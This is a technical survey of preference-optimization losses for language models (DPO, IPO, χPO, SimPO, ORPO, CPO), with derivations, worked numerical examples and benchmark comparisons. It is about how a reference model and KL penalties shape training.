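Besides the coverage problem, which concerns responses outside the preference pairs, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) describe a problem with the responses inside them in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO's optimal margin grows without limit as the fraction $p$ of labelers who prefer the chosen response approaches 1. At $p=1$, the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

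Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, in which case the observed $p$ is 1. If 80% of people would prefer the chosen response, the correct margin at $\beta=0.1$ is about 14 nats above the reference's, but the margin that minimizes the loss on the single label is infinite.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, since a reward model needs infinite reward differences to fit preferences with probability 0 or 1 exactly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, partly because engineers regularize it, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

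Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). Its objective replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that labelers prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed distribution, and subtracts a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the penalty as an infinite reward does. With $m_\theta$ and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ again for the margins of the policy and the reference, the loss on the pairs is, up to a constant factor,

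$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO gives the policy's margin a finite target, $1/(2\tau)$ above the reference's, and the loss rises if the margin exceeds it. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5 nats above the reference's margin, which multiplies the odds by about 150. If many people label the same pair and a fraction $p$ agrees, the best margin is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$ above the reference's, or 3 nats for $p=0.8$ and $\tau=0.1$. Training on a single label therefore produces an error of 2 nats in IPO and an infinite error in DPO.

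Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the difference on toy problems with a few actions and no language model. With three actions and one consistent label for each pair, DPO ended up always choosing the top action at every $\tau$ they tried (their $\tau$ is DPO's $\beta$), while IPO stayed near the reference when $\tau$ was large.

Because IPO's target is finite, a policy with zero IPO loss can still rank a pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference's margin, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, is below $-1/(2\tau)$. With a reference margin of −10 and $\tau=0.1$, the policy's margin at zero loss is −5, so the rejected response is still more likely.

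IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem either. At $\tau\approx0.46$ its target is $\log 3$, and policies 1 and 2 from the opening example both have zero loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many minimizers in their appendix. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the data and the reference cover the same responses. Song and colleagues prove that the reverse KL divergence can be infinite under IPO too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair but doesn't keep either probability near its reference value.

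Later work on IPO has the same limitation. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference and the distribution that the compared responses are sampled from. This separates the effect of the reference from that of the sampling distribution, but the result requires the sampling distribution to give every response a positive probability. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) claims that IPO "resolves issues of over-optimization in DPO" because its preferences have a limited range. IPO does prevent the reward gap within a pair from becoming infinite, but a policy can still move its probability to responses outside the pairs.

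### A stronger penalty than KL

HyPO restores RLHF's KL penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that even this penalty is too weak when the data cover the possible responses poorly.

If a response has a reference probability of one in a million and the policy gives it 10% of the time, the reverse KL divergence is only about 1.06 nats, which at $\beta=0.1$ is a penalty of about 0.1 in reward. If the estimated reward for this response is 2 too high, the error adds 0.2 to the policy's average estimated reward, which outweighs the penalty. A dataset sampled from the reference is unlikely to contain the response, so the data is unlikely to correct the estimate.

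Huang and colleagues measure coverage by $\mathcal{C}^\pi$, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses. It is 1 when the policy equals the reference and about 10,000 in the example. By a standard inequality, if the reward estimate has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ over the reference's responses, its average error over the policy's responses can be as large as $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi\varepsilon}$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is $4\times10^{-6}$, so this limit is 0.2, which is exactly the false gain.

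The chi-squared divergence equals $(\mathcal{C}^\pi-1)/2$, so a penalty on it restrains the quantity that lets reward errors grow. For the policy in the example, that penalty at $\beta=0.1$ would be about 500 instead of 0.1. Huang and colleagues build it into a variant of DPO, χPO, by changing the implicit reward. With $z=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, DPO uses $\beta\log z$ and χPO uses

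$$\beta\,(z+\log z)$$

The $z$ comes from the chi-squared divergence and the logarithm from KL. The method keeps the logarithm because an optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and the step that rewrites the reward in terms of the policy then fails. The method also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair.

For rewards between 0 and $R$, the KL-penalized optimum can multiply a response's reference probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, while the combined penalty limits the factor to about $1+R/\beta$. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. A response with a reference probability of one in a million could reach about 2% under the KL penalty but only about one in 90,000 under the combined penalty. A reward error on an unseen response therefore does little harm under the combined penalty.

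Huang and colleagues prove that the number of pairs χPO needs to match a given policy grows with that policy's own coverage coefficient, whereas in earlier theory for DPO it grows with the largest coefficient in the policy class. They also show that adding an SFT term (a loss that directly raises the probability of good responses) to DPO gives the same guarantee only if the policy class meets a convexity condition, which language models don't meet.

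The guarantee for χPO also has conditions. It assumes that the implicit rewards have a limited range, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. It also assumes that the pairs come from the reference model, but Song and colleagues point out that people often collect preference data beforehand from another source. The source matters because χPO, like DPO, evaluates its loss only on the pairs. In the opening example, its loss separates the two policies (0.59 for policy 1 and 0.64 for policy 2, before any clipping), but a policy with probabilities of about (0.04, 0.005, 0.955) has the same χPO loss as policy 1. If the pairs came from the reference, the third response would soon appear in one of them and the loss would distinguish this policy from policy 1, but the response might never appear in pairs from another source.

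A KL penalty that is too weak in the worst case can still be useful. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares online training that applies a KL penalty to fresh samples with training that rewards the policy's entropy and has no reference model. In these experiments, the KL-constrained methods stayed stable, while the entropy reward often led to overoptimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising as the real quality falls.

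### Short training runs

The usual reply to these arguments is that training stops long before it reaches the optima they describe. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, trained their DPO baseline for a single epoch at $\beta=0.1$, with a learning rate that fell from $5\times10^{-7}$ to zero. With roughly 42,000 pairs and 128 per update, that is a little over 300 updates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran 18,000 updates on their toy problems at a learning rate of 0.01, and acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting they describe.

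A good answer to the argument about infinite margins is that the gradient weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows. Under plain gradient descent at $\beta=0.1$, once the weight is small, each further rise of 23 nats in the margin takes about ten times as many updates as the one before, provided the gradients of the log-probabilities stay about the same size. An ordinary run of this kind therefore stops far short of an infinite margin. The toy experiments used Adam, which rescales gradients much as RMSprop does, and this probably helped DPO reach the extreme. A small learning rate limits divergence less than one might expect, because tiny changes to many parameters can add up to a large change in a response's log-probability.

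The coverage argument also holds for short runs. Policies 1 and 2 have a margin of only 1.1 nats, which a run can pass early on, and policies with equally good losses can have very different divergences at any stage of training. A short run does limit divergence, but the limit comes from the learning rate and the small number of updates. $\beta$ and the reference affect it only through the weights on the pairs.

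A single epoch can also move a policy a long way. Song and colleagues' DPO runs lasted one epoch and ended at 45 and 69 nats, with a learning rate six times the one that Afanasyev and Iov started from. To get those figures, Song and colleagues had to generate responses from the trained policy and compare their probabilities under both models, because the figures can't be calculated from the loss or the implicit rewards on a validation set of pairs.

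## SimPO, ORPO and CPO: training without a reference model

In DPO's loss, the reference model contributes one fixed number per pair, the offset. SimPO, ORPO and CPO leave this number out, so their losses depend only on the policy's probabilities, not on the starting model. Each method also changes other parts of the loss, and those changes affect chat quality at least as much as removing the reference does.

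### The three losses

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) is the closest to DPO. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced it for machine translation. Its pairs came from sets of three translations of one sentence, which automatic quality models scored. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred response, the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response, and the middle one played no part. Meng and colleagues give the full loss. With $m_\theta$ again for the policy's margin (the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's), it is

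$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,m_\theta)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The sigmoid term is DPO's loss without the reference model, so the implicit reward is $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The other term is an SFT term with weight $\lambda$.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* presents the sigmoid term as an approximation to DPO's loss with a uniform reference model, which gives every response the same probability and so makes every offset zero. The approximation is therefore good for pairs that the real reference model finds about equally likely, and poor for pairs whose offset is tens of nats. The paper adds the SFT term to keep the policy near the distribution of preferred translations. Unlike a reference model, which pulls the policy toward the starting model, this term pulls it toward the preferred responses in the dataset, which may come from people or from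 another model.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) grew out of an observation about SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses of a dialogue dataset. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the preferred ones. Both kinds of response belong to the same domain, and nothing in the SFT loss penalizes the rejected ones. ORPO adds a mild penalty. It uses the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities,

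$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a response. For a whole response with a probability of $10^{-60}$, the odds and the probability would be almost equal. They differ here because $p_\theta$ is an average per token and can easily be around one half. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO, like CPO, has an SFT term and no reference model, but unlike CPO, it normalizes for length and compares odds.

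Hong and colleagues applied ORPO directly to pretrained base models, so a single run replaced both SFT and preference training. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7B).

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) has neither a reference model nor an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

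SimPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the response's average log-probability per token. The target margin $\gamma$ is how much higher the preferred response's reward should be than the rejected one's, and is the same for every pair.

Dividing by length matters because long responses nearly always have lower log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 150, and both average −0.7 per token, so their log-probabilities are −210 and −105. Under CPO's sigmoid term, the preferred response would start 105 nats lower, and training would strongly increase the probability of long text. DPO's offset cancels this gap at the start of training, because the reference model has it too. SimPO cancels it by comparing the per-token averages, which are both −0.7.

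Values of $\beta$ aren't comparable between SimPO and DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5 for SimPO. Because SimPO normalizes by length, a $\beta$ of 2 amounts to 0.01 per nat of total log-probability for a 200-token response, the same as the DPO $\beta$ that worked best for Mistral 7B in tests by Liu, Liu and Cohan.

| Method | Score for a response | Target margin | SFT term |
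|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | none | no |
| CPO | $\beta\log\pi_\theta$ | none | yes |
| ORPO | log-odds of $p_\theta$ | none | yes |
| SimPO | $\beta\log p_\theta$ | $\gamma$ | no |

Removing the reference model also saves some time and memory. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less run time and 10% less memory for SimPO than for a standard DPO implementation. They add that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if it runs the reference model separately beforehand.

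### One pair under each loss

Take a pair whose preferred response has an average log-probability of −0.8 and whose rejected response has −0.6, so that the policy ranks them wrongly. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the argument of SimPO's sigmoid is

$$2(-0.8)-2(-0.6)-1=-1.4$$

and the loss is $\log(1+e^{1.4})\approx1.62$.

For ORPO, the two geometric means are $e^{-0.8}\approx0.449$ and $e^{-0.6}\approx0.549$. The odds are 0.816 and 1.216, and the difference between their logarithms is −0.40. The odds-ratio term is therefore $\log(1+e^{0.40})\approx0.91$, or 0.09 after multiplying by $\lambda=0.1$. The SFT term is 0.80, about 90% of the total loss of 0.89.

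The gradients are just as lopsided. ORPO's SFT term pushes the preferred response's average log-probability up with strength 1. The odds-ratio term adds 0.11 to this and pushes the rejected response's average log-probability down with strength 0.13. At this $\lambda$, ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning with a light penalty on the rejected response, as Hong and colleagues intended. SimPO pushes the two averages in opposite directions with equal strength, about 1.6 each.

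ORPO's gradient contains a factor of $1/(1-p_\theta)$ for each response. This factor grows with $p_\theta$, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when a response is unlikely. In the example it is 1.8 for the preferred response and 2.2 for the more probable rejected one, so the odds-ratio term pushes the rejected response down a little harder than the preferred one up.

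If the policy ranked the pair correctly, with average log-probabilities of −0.6 and −0.8, SimPO would still have a loss of 1.04 and a gradient weight of 0.65. Without $\gamma$, the weight would be 0.40. With $\gamma$, the weight falls to one half only when the preferred response leads by $\gamma/\beta=0.5$ nats per token, or 100 nats in total for two responses of 200 tokens. DPO gives every pair a weight of one half at the start of training.

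In CPO, the balance between the sigmoid term and the SFT term depends on whether the implementation sums or averages the SFT term over tokens. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses each have 100 tokens, their log-probabilities are −80 and −60 respectively, and $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$. The gradient with respect to the preferred response's log-probability then has magnitude 0.09 from the sigmoid term and 1 from the SFT term as written above, which is a sum. If the implementation averages the SFT term over the 100 tokens, its gradient drops to 0.01 and the sigmoid term dominates.

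### An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

DPO's loss follows from an objective that subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO's loss from an objective that adds an entropy bonus instead, building on the observation by Liu, Liu and Cohan that a loss without a reference has such an objective behind it:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\beta\,H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

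The entropy $H$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. This objective is the same as RLHF's with a uniform reference model. If there are $N$ possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of $1/N$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\log N-H(\pi)$$

so that subtracting $\beta$ times the divergence adds $\beta H(\pi)$ and a constant. The rest of the derivation has the same steps as DPO's. The optimal policy is

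$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\beta\log Z(x)$. As in DPO, the $\log Z(x)$ terms cancel in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is the preference probability inside CPO's sigmoid term.

If all rewards are equal, the best policy under RLHF's objective is the reference model, which writes fluent text, while the best policy under the entropy objective is the uniform distribution, which produces random strings of tokens. Under the entropy objective, any preference for fluent language therefore has to come from the reward or the training process. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, switching to a uniform reference changes the optimum at $\beta=1$ from (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) to (0.09, 0.24, 0.67).

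As $\beta$ grows, the best margin under DPO approaches the reference model's margin. Under the loss without a reference model, it approaches zero, where the two responses are equally likely, so raising $\beta$ doesn't pull the optimum toward the starting model.

The entropy bonus also rewards longer responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 times as many strings of 201 tokens as of 200, so a uniform distribution puts nearly all its probability on the longest responses allowed. Çağatan and Akgün point out that a policy can raise its entropy just by generating longer responses.

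They describe length normalization and $\gamma$ as empirical additions that don't follow from the derivation. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/|y|$ in the reward formula would make the coefficient of $\log Z(x)$ depend on length, so the term would no longer cancel between responses of unequal length. They describe the target margin $\gamma$ as a fixed substitute for the margin that the reference model supplies in DPO. Meng and colleagues rewrite DPO's loss in the same way, with $\beta\,m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of $\gamma$. This term varies from pair to pair and can have either sign, while SimPO's $\gamma$ is a single positive number.

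### What else can hold the policy near its start

Even without a reference model, the number and size of the updates limit how far the policy can move from the starting model. Meng and colleagues trained for one epoch with 128 pairs per update, which is about 500 updates on the roughly 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions with AI-scored responses. Their learning rates for SimPO ranged from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, at least 20 times lower than the $2\times10^{-5}$ they used for SFT.

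The training data can also help keep the policy close to the starting model. In two of their four setups, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt and used a ranking model to pick the best and the worst. The policy already gives such responses a reasonable probability, so learning to prefer one over another may require less change than learning from another model's text. Methods that include an SFT term also pull the policy toward the preferred responses.

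DPO and SimPO runs normally have the same kind of initialization, a low learning rate and short training, and they can use the same data. Comparing them therefore means comparing two anchored methods, of which only DPO also has an offset for each pair.

Meng and colleagues name three factors that preserve SimPO's general abilities without a KL penalty: a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers many domains and tasks, and the robustness of large language models when they learn from new data. They tested only the learning rate directly. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, rates of $4\times10^{-7}$, $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of 38.8, 44.6 and 53.7, but the highest rate also caused large losses in mathematics and knowledge. With Gemma 2 9B, rates from $6\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ made little difference to AlpacaEval 2 scores or to mathematics and knowledge scores.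 They can't explain the contrast except by some unknown difference between the two models.

Meng and colleagues didn't vary the diversity of the data or compare models of differing robustness, so the effects of those two factors are untested. They tried one, two and three epochs and found that one generally worked best, but they were comparing performance, not drift. They also measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, which suggests that all the factors together were enough to limit drift in those runs but doesn't show which ones mattered. They acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates, although they saw no such collapse with proper tuning.

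Adding an SFT term to SimPO lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4, though it helped in mathematics. The drop fits the worked example, in which an SFT term can easily outweigh the comparison between the two responses.

Çağatan and Akgün hypothesize that the fixed dataset and the target margin stabilize SimPO, and that this may be why it works offline while online training with an entropy bonus is often unstable. The margin is unlikely to stabilize training by itself, because a larger $\gamma$ keeps the gradient strong for longer.

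### SimPO's results in 2024

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They made the "Base" models by fine-tuning pretrained models on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. The "Instruct" models were finished chat models from Mistral and Meta. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which are statistically corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

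| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 10.8 or 12.3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 28.5 | 28.9 |

(The paper prints two different values for CPO on Llama-3-Base.)

SimPO beat DPO in all four setups, while ORPO and CPO lost to DPO in all four, so the absence of a reference model doesn't predict how well a method performs. ORPO started from the same fine-tuned checkpoints as the other methods, which worked better for it than starting from a pretrained base model. ORPO and CPO both include an SFT term, and their weaker results are consistent with SimPO's drop in performance when Meng and colleagues added one.

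*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* tuned every method but tried more settings for SimPO. Besides learning rates, it searched twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO and three values of $\beta$ for DPO. The larger search may account for a small part of SimPO's lead.

SimPO's lead over DPO also depends on the measure. When a better ranking model labeled the pairs, Llama-3-Instruct's length-corrected win rate was 53.7% with SimPO and 48.2% with DPO, but its raw win rate was 47.5% with both. SimPO's answers were about 11% shorter. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO led by 72.4% to 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but only by 59.1% to 58.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical prompts.

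Meng and colleagues then removed SimPO's parts one at a time, and in a separate experiment added the same parts to DPO. Together, the experiments let us compare losses that have the same form except for the reference model.

| Parts of the loss | Mistral-Base, no reference | Mistral-Base, reference | Mistral-Instruct, no reference | Mistral-Instruct, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization and γ | 21.5 | – | 32.1 | – |
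| Length normalization only | 16.8 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| γ only | 11.9 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Neither | – | 15.1 | – | 26.8 |

Length normalization is the more important of SimPO's two additions. Removing it lowered SimPO's score by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13 on Mistral-Instruct, putting it below plain DPO on both. Setting $\gamma$, the other addition, to zero lowered the score by 4.7 and 1.2 points, respectively.

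On Mistral-Base, DPO with length normalization scored 21.0, so it achieved nearly all of SimPO's gain over plain DPO while keeping the reference model. On Mistral-Instruct, length normalization made DPO worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The preference pairs for Mistral-Base had a strong length bias, but Mistral-Instruct was trained on pairs it had written itself, in which the preferred and rejected responses were about equally long.

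In three of the four matched comparisons, the version with a reference model scored 3 to 4 points higher. In the fourth, which used length normalization alone on Mistral-Instruct, it scored 9 points lower. These are single runs, and the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ may differ between the two experiments, so small differences mean little. But the results do show that the effect of a reference model depends on the rest of the loss and on the starting model and data.

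### Why another comparison favored DPO

Liu, Liu and Cohan found that a loss without a reference scored 12.8 on the same benchmark, while DPO scored 16.3. This does not contradict SimPO's result, because the loss they tested was CPO's sigmoid term alone, with no length normalization, no $\gamma$ and no SFT term. They also started from a Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat and trained on UltraFeedback, so their score belongs in the empty cell at the bottom of the "Mistral-Base, no reference" column. It is below both scores for plain DPO, 15.1 and 16.3, which agrees with the ablation in which SimPO without length normalization fell to 11.9.

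The training runs also differed. Liu, Liu and Cohan used 32 pairs per update and up to three epochs, while Meng and colleagues used 128 pairs and one epoch. These differences aren't needed to explain why SimPO did well and the bare loss didn't.

Liu, Liu and Cohan tested a third loss, which scores a response by how probable it makes the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this amounts to replacing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ in DPO with the starting model's probability of the response without the prompt, so the method still has a reference. It scored 13.6, and its answers averaged 389 in length, close to DPO's 359 and far below the 745 of the loss without a reference. Like the conditional probability, the unconditional probability falls as a response gets longer, so it can cancel much of the length effect even though it doesn't measure whether the response answers the prompt.

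The losses differed, for example, in the probability they gave the marker that ends a response. DPO opened a wider gap between the marker's probability in preferred responses and in rejected ones. The loss without a reference gave the marker more extreme probabilities but distinguished less between the two kinds of response. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that the reference stabilizes the model's behavior. Length normalization may provide some of the same stability. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

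Whether DPO beats ORPO also depends on $\beta$. Liu, Liu and Cohan took ORPO's score of 14.7 from the public leaderboard. It is higher than their DPO score for Mistral 7B at $\beta=0.1$, the usual setting at the time, but lower than their DPO score at $\beta=0.01$. Hong and colleagues had argued that ORPO was better partly by comparing it with Zephyr, a DPO model trained at $\beta=0.1$. When they trained Llama 2 7B with SFT and DPO themselves, the outputs were too poor to evaluate, which suggests a failed baseline more than a weakness of DPO.

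### Comparisons with matched tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained every method with the same pipeline, starting from the same SFT model. They also ran the same search for each method, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. ORPO normally has no $\beta$, so they added one that multiplies its log-odds, and they removed its SFT term.

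They tested the removal first, on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 |
| Original ORPO, from the pretrained base model | 14.8 |
| Original ORPO, after an SFT stage | 13.4 |
| ORPO without its SFT term, after an SFT stage | 24.1 |
| DPO, after an SFT stage | 23.4 |

When ORPO followed a separate SFT stage, dropping its SFT term raised its score by more than 10 points. The gap of 0.7 between this version and DPO is smaller than the standard error of either score, and DPO was ahead in raw win rate (20.0 against 17.8) and on Arena-Hard (17.5 against 15.3). Much of ORPO's poor results in earlier comparisons seems to come from its SFT term. The version that matched DPO has no reference model or SFT term, so only the starting point, the data and the limits on training constrain it.

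Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the SFT term may be redundant because the odds-ratio term, when expanded, already contains $-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. But the expansion also contains a term that partly offsets it. When both probabilities are small, the two terms combine into an expression that depends only on the ratio between $p_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $p_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so it does not prevent the preferred response's probability from falling. The experiment is better evidence than the algebra for dropping the SFT term.

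With tuning, the remaining methods were hard to tell apart. When Llama 3.2 3B summarized Reddit posts, the summaries from DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO won 90% to 92% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard, with Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored 19.0, IPO 19.1, ORPO 20.9 and SimPO 21.5, with confidence intervals of about ±2 points. With Mistral 7B, SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard, but IPO, which has a reference model, scored highest on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

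The difference was larger between these four methods, which depend on the gap between two responses, and four others that score each response by itself. Those four others scored between 13.5 and 17.3 on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, and three of them use a reference model. To test this division, the researchers compared it with all 70 ways of splitting the eight methods into two groups of four. It gave the largest difference on every measure for the 8B model, so its p-value was 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest the test can produce. Results for the 3B model were mixed.

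Their proposed explanation is that methods that score responses separately keep raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one even after the policy ranks the pair correctly, which uses capacity that could go toward harder pairs. Including a reference model in the score made no consistent difference. These findings apply to models of 3 to 14 billion parameters trained on fixed pairs, and those about chat quality rely on AI judges.

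A reference model may matter more when the starting model has had little SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained starting models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 208,000 conversations. With 5% to 10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score. Between 1% and 5%, DPO and IPO did best, ahead of SimPO and ORPO, possibly because updates without a reference model do more harm to a policy that hasn't yet learned to answer well. But at 3%, among the methods that score each response separately, the three with a reference model did worse than the one without. The researchers had also tuned each method for starting models with full SFT, and those settings may suit some methods better than others when SFT data are scarce.

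## How the reference preserves the starting model's ranking of responses

For many preference pairs, the starting model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. According to a common argument, a reference model preserves such rankings. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective multiplies the reference odds between two responses by a factor that depends on their rewards. If the reward difference is limited, so is the factor, and the initial ranking remains when the reference odds favor the rejected response strongly enough. A loss without a reference doesn't include these odds, so its optimum ranks responses by reward alone.

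If the reference margin is −40, the rejected response starts out $e^{40}$ times as likely as the preferred one. At $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response becomes more likely only if its reward is more than 4 higher, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that over 98% of labelers prefer it. If 90% do, the optimal margin is about −18, and the rejected response is still 66 million times as likely. With the same labels and no reference, the optimal margin is +22.

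This reasoning is correct for exact optima. DPO as people actually run it departs from it in several places.

### Trained models are far from the optimum

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models it covers score below 60% on common datasets. Two of them, Tulu 2 and Zephyr, have published versions from before and after DPO. The table gives their accuracy on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human judgments on dialogues, and on Alpaca Farm, where several people judged each pair.

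| Model | HH-RLHF, total log-probability | HH-RLHF, average per token | Alpaca Farm, total | Alpaca Farm, average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |

DPO barely changed the rankings. Accuracies for total log-probability are below 50% largely because preferred responses tend to be longer. These models may not have been trained on either dataset, but a controlled experiment on training pairs gave a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with three seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the improvement in the loss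 came from wider margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

For Alpaca Farm, the paper calculates from the labelers' votes that perfect optimization would give both DPO models a median accuracy of 99% over five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. That is plausible for small values, since at $\beta=0.01$ a vote of three to one moves the optimal margin by 110 nats. The lowest figures, 90% and 91%, look too high, because at $\beta=10$ even a vote that the paper counts as 99.9% moves the margin by only 0.7 nats. At small $\beta$, though, the optimum can't explain the gap between 42% and nearly 100%. The trained models keep the old rankings mainly because training stops long before it would have reversed them.

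The assumption of a limited reward difference also fails for most DPO datasets, because each pair has only one label and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. A policy trained for long enough would rank every training pair as labeled, whatever the reference. The argument from the optimum applies better to RLHF, where rewards usually stay finite.

### How hard a ranking is to flip

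*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* also proves a simple condition for a single pair. If the reference margin is $-c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is no higher than

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta c}\right)$$

Training starts at a loss of 0.69. The table shows how far the loss has to fall at $\beta=0.1$. The last column estimates how many more updates DPO needs to bring the policy's margin to zero than the same loss without a reference. The estimate assumes plain gradient descent on one pair, with log-probability gradients of constant size.

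| Reference margin | Labelers who must agree for the optimum to flip the ranking | DPO loss at the flip | Updates with DPO, relative to no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 62% | 0.47 | 1.3 times |
| −10 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.7 times |
| −40 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 12 times |
| −80 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 330 times |

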